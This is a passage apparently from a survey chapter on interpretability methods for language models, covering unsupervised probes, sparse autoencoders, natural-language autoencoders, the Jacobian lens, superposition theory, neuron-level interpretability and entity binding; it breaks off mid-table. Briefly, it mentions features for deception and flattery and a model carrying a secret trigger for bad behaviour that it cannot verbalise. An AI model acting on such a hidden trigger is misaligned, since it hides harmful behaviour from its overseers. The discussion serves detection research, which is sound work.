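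But many other properties obey the same rule. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe tracking any yes–no property of the questions can reach the lowest possible loss. For example, a probe could give 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version when a question contains the letter "z", and the reverse when it doesn't. The probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero, as it would be for a perfect truth probe. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear one exists. That depends on what is prominent in the activations.

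Probes trained without labels can pick up whatever feature is most prominent in the prompts instead of the one researchers want. In one experiment, researchers took prompts that ask whether a movie review is positive and randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each. On the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, the probes' accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance (50%), and a substantial number of them sorted the prompts by the added word with 100% accuracy. Real datasets rarely contain random added words, but they do contain opinions, which also misled the probes. When the prompt reported what a character called Alice thought of the review, the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This is a serious problem for a method meant to separate a model's knowledge from claims in the surrounding text.

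Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found out why the method so easily picks up features other than truth. They trained probes with only one of the two loss terms on five datasets where the full method works well. Average accuracies were 60–70% with the consistency term alone and 81–100% with the confidence term alone. The consistency term, which expresses the rule of logic that motivated the method, therefore contributes less to its accuracy. The confidence term rewards extreme outputs, which are easiest to get along directions where the activations vary a lot. Truth is often one of those directions when the data consist of matched true and false statements, but the presence of an added word can be another.

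Schouten and Bloem propose looking for a direction along which the two vectors in each pair nearly cancel, relative to how much the activations vary along it overall. This turns the search into a standard matrix problem with an exact solution. Accuracy stays about the same, and the result no longer depends on the probe's random starting point.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses the distraction problem more directly. It sorts the activations into clusters and normalises each cluster separately, which should mostly remove differences such as "Banana" versus "Shed" before the probe is trained. This can only deal with distractions that the clustering picks up. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of other methods on political statements rated for accuracy.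 Most sorted the statements by political leaning even when the prompt was about factual correctness. Combining several probes, or adding labels from an easier task, helped only partly.

Some failures of this kind are unavoidable. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a label-free method that did no better than guessing when the "better" poem of each pair was the one that mentioned the sun. No method could infer such an arbitrary preference from the poems alone. Contrast-consistent search also relies on the researcher, who has to write the contrast pairs that determine what the probe can find.

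### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to find features without paired examples or a property chosen in advance. They run ordinary text through a language model, collect the activation vectors, and train a small network to rebuild each vector from a few directions in a large learned set. They assume that superposition is real, so that each vector is a sum of a few features out of very many. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the technique to research on sparse coding that goes back to the 1990s.

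The network has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a list of feature strengths *f*:

*f* = ReLU(W*x* + *b*)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most features can be exactly off. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction d*ᵢ* and adds up the results, plus a constant vector *c*:

*x̂* = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + *c*

Training adjusts W, *b*, *c* and the directions to minimise

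|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The left-hand term measures how badly the network rebuilds the vector. The right-hand term penalises every active feature, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. This penalty replaces the labels used in other methods. With more directions than dimensions, the network could rebuild the same vector in endless ways, and the penalty favours those that use few features.

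A small example shows both how this works and where it fails. Suppose the activation space is a plane in which the model stores three features, along unit vectors 120° apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose the encoder uses the same three vectors as the rows of W, with *b* and *c* set to zero. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, then *x* = (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns (1, 0), which equals *x*.

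Now suppose features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1. The vector is (0.5, 0.87), and its dot products with the three feature directions are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The encoder activates the correct two features, but each at strength one half, so the decoder returns a vector half as long as the original. The two features' directions point partly against each other, so each feature reduces the other's dot product by half.

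Different encoder weights can't fix this. To compute feature 1's strength correctly, its row of W*x* + *b* would have to equal 1 at d₁, d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + d₃. Because these three points don't lie on one line, a linear formula that equals 1 at all of them equals 1 everywhere in the plane, even where no feature is active. In a space with thousands of dimensions, directions can be much closer to perpendicular, so the errors are smaller. But the penalty on active features adds a separate error. When only feature 1 is active in the example, the loss is lowest at a strength of 1 − λ/2, so training pulls the computed strength slightly below 1.

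### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. Many of the features were abstract. The one for the Golden Gate Bridge was active on mentions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on activations from text. Another was active on many kinds of bugs in computer code. When the researchers amplified it, the model predicted an error message for code that had no bugs. The researchers also found features for deception and flattery.

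The inventory had large gaps. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, which leaves up to a third unexplained. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active on a sample of ten million tokens. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. If a concept is missing from a sparse autoencoder, that is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. (Whether the features that do appear belong to the model or partly to the method is a separate question, which comparisons with random networks and random directions help to answer.)

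### Giving the features names

A trained autoencoder returns numbered features without names. To find out what feature 4,017 is about, someone has to read the passages that activate it most and guess what they have in common. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of features, so language models now do most of it.

OpenAI researchers introduced the usual procedure for describing features in 2023. They applied it to single neurons, and others adapted it to sparse autoencoders. A language model reads the passages that activate the feature most strongly and writes a short description. A language model then receives only the description and some other passages, and predicts how active the feature will be on each word. The better the predictions match the real activations, the higher the description scores. If the Golden Gate Bridge feature were described as "bridges", the predictions would be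 too high on passages about the Brooklyn Bridge, which would lower the score.

A high score shows that the description predicts when a feature is active, but it is weak evidence of how later layers use the feature. The description also tends to fit the strongest activations best, because the model that wrote it was given only those. The feature may respond weakly to a much wider range of text.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

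Two methods that Anthropic published in 2026 produce words directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) keeps the basic idea of an autoencoder but replaces the list of feature strengths with a piece of text. The method uses two modified copies of the language model being studied. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a single activation vector in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, has to reproduce the original vector from the description alone.

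Text can't be adjusted by tiny amounts the way a number can, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the rebuilt vector is to the original. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. This objective doesn't require the text to make sense, and in early experiments the text sometimes degenerated into gibberish while the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, they first train both the verbaliser and the reconstructor on passages for which another model, Claude Opus 4.5, rather than a human, has guessed what a language model would be processing at that point.

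The descriptions account for 30–40% of the variation in the activations after this preparation, and 60–80% after reinforcement learning. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowers these figures only slightly, so the two copies don't seem to be communicating through a hidden code.

The descriptions helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. They kept mentioning a Russian-speaking user well before the answer began, which led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. In a separate test, the researchers edited a description to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", rebuilt activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time.

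The descriptions also contain many false statements. For example, one description, generated from a text about Korean historical records, named a source that the text didn't mention. The rate of these errors stayed roughly constant throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes are more reliable than claims about details, and that claims repeated over several neighbouring tokens are more often true. So they use the descriptions to generate hypotheses, which they check in other ways.

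It is also hard to know how much of a description comes from the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examined two earlier verbalisers, which answer questions about activations and have no reconstructor. In Llama 3.1, the better of the two got 64% of factual questions right on average, and the same model got the same score from the input text alone. When Li and colleagues gave the verbaliser knowledge that the model under study lacked, the answers often reflected the verbaliser's knowledge.

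The reconstructor gives only weak protection against made-up content, even though such content shouldn't help to rebuild the vector. A natural language autoencoder on Qwen2.5-7B whose initial guesses were entirely implausible still rebuilt the activations almost as well as one that started from sensible guesses, and 99.3% of its statements were implausible. A good reconstruction score therefore doesn't show that the sentences behind it are accurate, so judging them depends mostly on the independent checks.

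### The words a model is ready to say

The other method, the Jacobian lens, comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. It needs no second network. For every token in the vocabulary, it calculates a direction that makes the model more likely to output that token, immediately or later in the text.

The calculation starts with a small change to the activation at some layer. This change passes through the remaining layers and alters the activations at the last layer, for the same token and for later ones. A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes the effect. On a single prompt the matrix mixes two things. A change towards "spider" might favour "eight" where the question is about legs and "web" where it is about homes. The paper therefore averages over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

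*J* = average of ∂(activation at the last layer) / ∂(activation at this layer)

The averaging leaves mostly the tendency to output "spider" itself. Multiplying an activation by *J* and then by the matrix that normally turns the last activation into token scores gives a ranked list of words.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranks high in the lens output for the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component of the activations with an "ant" component, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

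Typically about 25 of the lens's directions are active at once, and they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. This small part has a disproportionate effect on what the model reports. The researchers asked the model to think of an item in some category, such as a sport, and to name it. They took a representation of a different item and split it into a part that the lens directions could express, which held 6–7% of its variation, and the rest. Swapping in the lens part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest.

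The model also uses the same information in ways that bypass these directions. After the model read a passage in Spanish, swapping the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one changed the author it named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. The paper compares the directions to the "global workspace" in a neuroscience theory, which holds that the brain makes a small selection of its contents widely available for reasoning and report.

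Each direction in the lens corresponds to a token, so it has a name from the start. This makes the results easy to read, but in the basic version, a concept that takes several tokens to express has no direction of its own. The lens also shows mostly noise in the first third of the network. It misses most features that sparse autoencoders find. Many of those concern low-level syntax and bookkeeping, which people can name even if the model isn't about to output those names.

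### Could some features have no human name?

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers keep finding familiar concepts in language models partly because of how they search. Probes start with a concept, and even when a method needs no labels, people tend to judge it by whether they can name what it finds. The Jacobian lens can return only tokens, and a natural language autoencoder can return only text. Sparse autoencoders are better suited to finding features we have no name for, because they learn features before anyone tries to name them.

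Pierucci and colleagues use the term "xeno-representation" for a distinction that a model represents and uses but that no human concept adequately captures. An idea doesn't qualify just because it is novel. Anyone who knows about women and fish can understand the idea of a mermaid, even though mermaids don't exist. Pierucci and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a feature that is active on a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that doesn't resolve as expected, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a late branch that changes the result of a program. People might call this feature "violated expectation", but the model's distinction could be more precise than that and match no human concept.

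They support the possibility with a counting argument. Each property of the model's internal state corresponds to the set of states that have it. If there are infinitely many possible states, there are uncountably many such sets but only countably many finite descriptions, so some properties have no finite description. Real computers have finitely many states, so for them the argument is about the length of descriptions. An activation vector of just ten binary numbers has 1,024 possible states and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible properties, a number with 309 digits. Most of these properties have no description much shorter than a list of whether each state has the property.

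The counting argument is correct, but it is weak evidence that language models represent indescribable properties. It applies equally to a thermostat with enough internal states, and nobody thinks a thermostat has concepts beyond human understanding. Almost all of the properties it counts are arbitrary sets of states that would not be useful for a network to track. Pierucci and colleagues accept that whether trained models use any indescribable properties is an empirical question. We might also expect fewer of them than the argument suggests, because language models learn mainly from text that people wrote.

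Their proposal for an empirical search is more useful. A candidate must appear reliably across many contexts, and changing it must have specific, repeatable effects on the model. Attempts to describe it must keep failing or disagreeing, even though the structure stays stable. A researcher could then know exactly where a feature is and what it does to the output without being able to say what it means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a related worry about their own method, which is that a model with a secret trigger for bad behavior might be unable to put the trigger into words, although other tools could detect it. But a person could understand the trigger once it was found, so this would be a limit on the model's ability to report and not on human concepts.

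The hardest part of the search is showing that no name fits a feature, since there may be one that nobody has thought of yet. The first researchers to probe the Othello network thought of discs as black or white, which makes its directions for single squares look baffling, but "mine" and "theirs" describe them simply. A feature may also be hard to name because the sparse autoencoder has merged several ordinary features or split one in an unnatural place. The unnamed feature would then be a product of the method, and the model would not be using it.

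## Are the features found without labels the model's own?

A sparse autoencoder returns a list of features for almost any collection of vectors, so getting a list doesn't show that the model uses those features. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard statistics of the time picked out parts of its brain that appeared to respond to the emotional content. Sparse autoencoders can similarly yield plausible-looking features from networks with random weights.

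An autoencoder could find a genuine feature for the word "dog" even in a random network, because such a network still turns different words into different vectors. But it would be a feature of the text, and the network would not use it. A convincing test needs either a case in which researchers know the true features, or a comparison with a dictionary (an autoencoder's set of directions) that could not have learned those features properly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

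### A test with known answers

Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors with 100 entries, each made by adding up about 20 features from a list of 3,200 random directions. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with room for exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at once. The designs differ mainly in how they keep the number of active features low. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for every vector. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so one vector can use more features than another. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

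In the first version of the test, all the features were equally common. TopK found 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variation in the vectors but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, learned a close match (a cosine above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200. In the second version, some features were thousands of times more common than others, which is closer to what researchers see in real models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variation, but TopK found only 43% of the features and the other three found 7–9%.

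In the second version, the features they recovered were almost all common ones. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all the activity in this set-up, so missing the rare ones has little effect on the score. This partly explains how a dictionary can score well while missing so many features. The first version is more troubling because none of its features are rare. Three of the designs found a different set of directions that rebuilt the vectors fairly well, and the reconstruction score did not reveal this.

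The test is hard, though. With 20 random directions active in only 100 dimensions, interference changes the dot product for a feature by about half of that feature's typical strength. Real activation vectors have thousands of entries, so their features may interfere less. But real features, unlike the synthetic ones, are not active independently of each other, and Korznikov and colleagues expect this to make the real problem harder.

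### Autoencoders with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues asked whether trained autoencoders do better than ones with some parts held at or near random values. Most of their comparisons use layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and autoencoders with 73,728 features each.

Three baselines limit what training can change. In the frozen decoder, each feature has a fixed random direction, but training can still adjust the encoder, which determines when each feature is active. In the frozen encoder, fixed random weights determine what each feature responds to, and training adjusts only the feature's threshold and direction. In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions start out random and can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

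Besides reconstruction, they used three common tests. To test interpretability, they scored a feature's automated description by how accurately a language model could use it to identify which of 100 new passages activated the feature, as half of them did. For probing, they picked the single feature that best separated, say, positive reviews from negative ones, and measured how accurately it classified new examples. For editing, they swapped feature strengths between tokens such as "Paris" and "Tokyo", aiming to make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

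The baselines scored about the same as the trained autoencoders. Their scores were 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. Guessing would score 0.5 on the first two, so on those the baselines achieved at least 86% of the autoencoders' improvement over guessing.

These headline figures hide large differences between the baselines. Here are the results for reconstruction (with JumpReLU) and editing (with BatchTopK):

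| Autoencoder | Variation explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

On these two tests, only the soft-frozen decoder comes close, and its directions are less random than the name suggests. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with almost any other direction, so training can move it a long way towards a useful one. The soft-frozen decoder's results therefore show that approximate directions are good enough for these tests, but not that random ones are.

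The probing result casts more doubt on the test. The fully frozen decoder scored 0.70 in one comparison, the same as the trained autoencoder, and even the frozen encoder scored 0.65. Among tens of thousands of features, some will track a concept by chance. The frozen encoder did worse on interpretability, where only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

A near-tie means that a good score on the test isn't enough to show that a dictionary contains the model's own features. The trained dictionary could still be right, because two dictionaries can get the same score for different reasons. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the evaluations rather than a final judgment on sparse autoencoders, and propose that any new design should at least clearly beat these baselines.

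### How reliable are the benchmarks?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each benchmark in SAEBench, the standard collection, five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed. He used the spread in scores to calculate how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is likely to be real. The threshold was 0.035 for probing with one feature and 0.016 for interpretability.

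We can apply these thresholds to the near-ties, since Chanin also used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The 0.03 gap in probing could easily be noise, but the 0.03 gap in interpretability is probably real if the two studies' measurements were about equally noisy. So the trained features seem slightly easier to describe than the baseline ones.

Two other benchmarks did much worse. One removes the features most closely associated with a category, such as a profession, and checks whether a probe for that category loses more accuracy than probes for other categories. The other trains a deliberately biased probe, for example on data in which all the doctors are men, and checks whether removing features corrects the bias. When Chanin removed 500 features at a time, both scores fell as the autoencoder trained, which, taken at face value, would mean that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one.

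Chanin also trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, three times each. On several benchmarks, including SAEBench's original one-feature probing test, a different variant scored best in each of the three repetitions, so a researcher who trained each variant only once would have chosen one because of its random seed. The most reliable test was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5, but such similar autoencoders were hard to distinguish even with that test.

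### Do two training runs find the same features?

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features when only the random seed differs. If the features were the model's own units, we might expect each training run to find the same ones. Other researchers found that a broad feature in a small dictionary often splits into narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Both results suggest that the model's activations don't fully determine which features the method finds.

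Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a stable core exists despite this variation. They assume that each of the model's vectors is a sum of a few features from a fixed list, or dictionary, that the features' directions don't interfere too much, and that every combination of features occurs in sufficient variety. They prove that this dictionary is unique in a strong sense. No other dictionary can describe all the vectors exactly with fewer features per vector, and one with fewer features in total would need at least twice as many active at once for some inputs.

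They illustrate the idea with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which takes a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the sidewalk. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient once the two sometimes occur apart.

A second theorem covers dictionaries too small to include every feature, as those of real autoencoders are. It predicts that they recover the most common features first, and that larger dictionaries keep these and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this by training autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. Of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries, 73% for one model and 69% for the other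 had a match in every larger dictionary. Common features were more likely to have these matches, as the theorem predicts.

When dictionaries were trained on different collections of text, 26–59% of their features matched. The baseline was principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. At most 15% of those matched, and usually about 1%, so the overlap between features isn't simply a result of the collections being alike.

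Some of the features that didn't persist seem to be mixtures. One feature in a 4,096-feature dictionary was active both on mathematical transformations and on a question about whether Autobots are stronger than Decepticons (two groups of robots in the Transformers franchise). In the largest dictionary, separate features responded to the franchise and to electrical transformers. Someone who saw only the smaller dictionary might have concluded that the model had a strange concept of its own.

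These results fit the synthetic test better than they first appear to, because in both, autoencoders find common features and miss many rare ones. But a cosine of 0.7 is a loose standard, since it allows two directions to be about 45° apart. Peng and colleagues also varied the dictionary size and the training text, so their results don't show how much changes with the seed alone. Features that several dictionaries share might reflect common topics in the text without playing any part in the model's later computation.

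### How many features could a model store?

Sparse autoencoders rest on the assumption of superposition, and the theorem by Garg and colleagues limits how far it can go when later layers have to read the features linearly. As before, at most *k* of *m* possible features are active at once. If their strengths lie between −1 and 1 and every reading must be within ε of the true strength, the smallest sufficient number of dimensions, *d*, lies between two bounds:

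constant × (*k*² / log *k*) × log(*m*/*k*) ≤ *d* ≤ constant × *k*² × log *m*

The two constants differ and depend on ε. The lower bound also requires *m* to be large compared with *k*³.

The upper bound comes from choosing directions at random. In a large enough space, all the directions will be so close to perpendicular that the dot product of any two is below ε/*k*. With *k* features active, the interference then adds up to less than ε. The proof gives a usable number, because slightly more than 4(*k*/ε)² ln *m* dimensions are always enough. If we set ε to 0.5, so that a reading can distinguish a fully active feature from an absent one, we get:

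| Possible features | Active at once | Sufficient dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 22,000 |
| 1 billion | 10 | 33,000 |
| 1 million | 20 | 88,000 |
| 34 million | 300 | 25 million |

The last row roughly matches the largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet, and 25 million dimensions is far more than any language model has.

That doesn't rule out superposition on this scale, because the guarantee covers even the worst combination of features, in which all the interference adds up. In a typical combination, most of it cancels. With random directions, about 50,000 dimensions would be enough to read all 34 million features to the same accuracy in more than nine combinations out of ten. A model that tolerates occasional errors can therefore store far more features than the table suggests.

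The lower bound on *d* holds however the features' directions and probes are arranged. How strongly each feature's probe responds to every feature's direction can be listed in a table with *m* rows and *m* columns, ideally with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Garg and colleagues show that when *d* is too small, the table is far enough from this ideal that some probe must respond to at least 2*k* other features by more than ε/*k* each. At least *k* of those responses have the same sign, so activating those *k* features together produces an error larger than ε. The constant in the bound is unspecified, so we know how the required *d* grows but not its size. With a million possible features, going from 10 to 20 active ones multiplies the bound by about 2.9. Adding a threshold to the readout, as the encoder of a sparse autoencoder does, doesn't reduce the required *d* much.

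The theorem also helps with a disagreement among researchers over whether a feature's "true" direction is its encoder vector, which reads the feature, or its decoder vector, which writes it. Garg and colleagues show that the reading and writing vectors can be almost perpendicular, so they can differ without either being wrong. The main requirement is that each reading vector be nearly perpendicular to the writing vectors of the other features.

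### The case for single neurons

Much of the early evidence that trained models use superposition came from neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as one in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition explained these neurons well. A network with more features than neurons has to use some neurons for more than one feature, and it might combine unrelated features because they rarely occur together.

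In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers, including himself, misread this evidence. When he and Chris Olah first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata has now retrained the model with later improvements to network design, keeping its size and training data the same, and finds 99–100% of its last-layer neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated things. For example, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, where a larger network had a neuron for each kind.

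Cammarata's evidence for language models is more preliminary. He counts the positive and negative ends of each neuron separately, and estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of them have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures can be explained by how the neuron developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing.

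A companion paper in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gave firmer measurements. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of the neurons, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, compared with random text. The soft-frozen autoencoder's features scored 88% on a similar test, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. A stronger result came from replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.

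Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), a study from Anthropic's Fellows programme, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both on a question about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions seem unrelated, but the neuron pushes the model towards "John" in both cases (the tool is called John the Ripper). In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

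This is a good test because a neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector. If the vector mixed two unrelated concepts, the neuron would add both whenever it fired, even when the text involved only one. But Shone and Dunlap read the vectors with the Jacobian lens, which could miss a second concept that has no single-token name, so the true rate of mixing may be higher than 1%.

They also found that a single fact usually depends on many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to it. In a second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) steered models with neurons chosen for their meaning, which worked about as well as trained methods. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

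### Replies, and what would settle the dispute

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models within a family needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, an explanation of one token that listed them all would be far too long to read.

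The reply also counts the neurons in Goodfire's own model again, this time including an expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues had left out. Under their rule, the model now keeps about 18% of its active neurons, compared with 7.8% in the original count. That is still fairly sparse, but these counts measure only whether neurons are active, not whether each one has a single meaning.

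Part of the dispute disappears if we distinguish the residual stream from the MLP neurons. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the stream but not in the neurons. She argues that the stream needs compression much more, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Readable neurons may even require superposition in the stream. Far more neurons write to the stream than it has dimensions, so if most of them add something distinct, it must hold more meanings than dimensions. The storage theorem and Goodfire's findings could then both be right.

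The remaining disagreement is about whether neurons themselves mix unrelated features. One way to test this is to shrink a language model. If superposition is right, its neurons will combine more unrelated things, while Cammarata expects them to represent broader but sensible categories, as he found in image models. Another way is to look for later neurons that recover a concept from a combination of earlier neurons, none of which is about that concept. Researchers once thought they had found such a case, a car feature spread over several dog neurons, but Cammarata reports that nothing in the network uses that combination. He knows of no other published example. Finding several such cases in modern language models would be strong evidence for superposition in neurons, and a thorough search that found none would count against it.

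Both tests depend on someone deciding which things are related, and with enough ingenuity people can connect almost anything. "Do it yourself" looks unrelated to "iy" until you know how the neuron developed. A simple control would be to mix real neurons with fake ones, each made by combining the activating passages of two randomly chosen neurons, and give them to the same judges without saying which are real. If the judges found one main job in most of the fake neurons too, the 90% figure would mean very little. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of that figure.

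## How do models represent the entities and relations in a discourse?

After reading "The table was made in Australia, the brush was designed in France", a language model has to track which country goes with which object and relation. Adding up one direction for each object and country wouldn't be enough, because the sum would be the same if the two countries changed places. The model also has to encode which attribute belongs to which entity, which researchers call binding. It can learn in training that Paris is in France, but each text creates new links between entities and attributes, so the model has to represent those in its activations.

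### Matching tags

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied texts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then ask which city one of them lives in. They propose that the activation vector at each name or country is roughly a sum of two parts:

activation at "Alice" ≈ content of "Alice" + person tag 1

activation at "France" ≈ content of "France" + country tag 1

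"Bob" and "Thailand" each carry a tag numbered 2. The model answers a question about Bob by retrieving the country whose tag matches Bob's. The two tags in a pair can be different vectors, as long as later layers can match them.

If this is right, swapping the tags should swap the answers. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activation at the second country over many texts and subtracted the average at the first. The countries roughly cancel, which leaves the difference between the tags. They then added this difference to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's. In the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. The score only compares the places named in the text, so an accuracy near zero means the model put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the people's tags had the same effect, and swapping both kinds of tag restored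 accuracy to at least 97%. Using random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The tags also work outside the task they come from. In texts with three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones calculated from other tasks. The model answered 71% of questions correctly with tags from a task about coloured shapes and 47% with tags from short biographies, compared with 88% with the original task's own tags and 33% expected from guessing. When the researchers moved two tags close together, the model could no longer tell the pairs apart, which suggests that it matches tags by their distance. They found this mechanism in every sufficiently large model they tried from two families, although one question format relied on a different mechanism.

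### The order of mention

When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the positions that the model assigns to the two people, its answers barely changed, so the tags are not simply token positions. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) argue in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* that what matters is the order of mention, meaning whether something is the first, second or third of its kind.

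Their texts list seven objects in seven boxes, beginning with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They took Llama2-7B's activations at the box's letter in the question and found the directions along which these vary most. In the middle layers, the boxes lay along one of these directions in the order the text lists them. They then moved the activation for Box Z along this direction in equal steps. After one step, the model answered that Box Z contains the stone, and after two, the map. The steps didn't exactly match the spacing between boxes, so the third step gave the map again and the fourth skipped an object.

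Dai and colleagues separated order from token position by putting filler such as "I will find out that" in front of the list, which shifts every token without changing the order of the boxes. The position along the direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with the filler's length.

A further test makes it less clear that the direction encodes binding. The researchers rewrote the texts so that the objects and boxes were scattered around, with no object in any box. The order indices of the objects and boxes still matched almost as well as before. So the model seems to number the things in a text whether or not they are related, and to use the numbers to find the answer when they are related.

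### Three ways to find an answer

Numbering works well for short lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups and found that it becomes unreliable in the middle. They designed pairs of prompts in which different retrieval methods would lead to different answers:

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
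| Group 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Group 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Group 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
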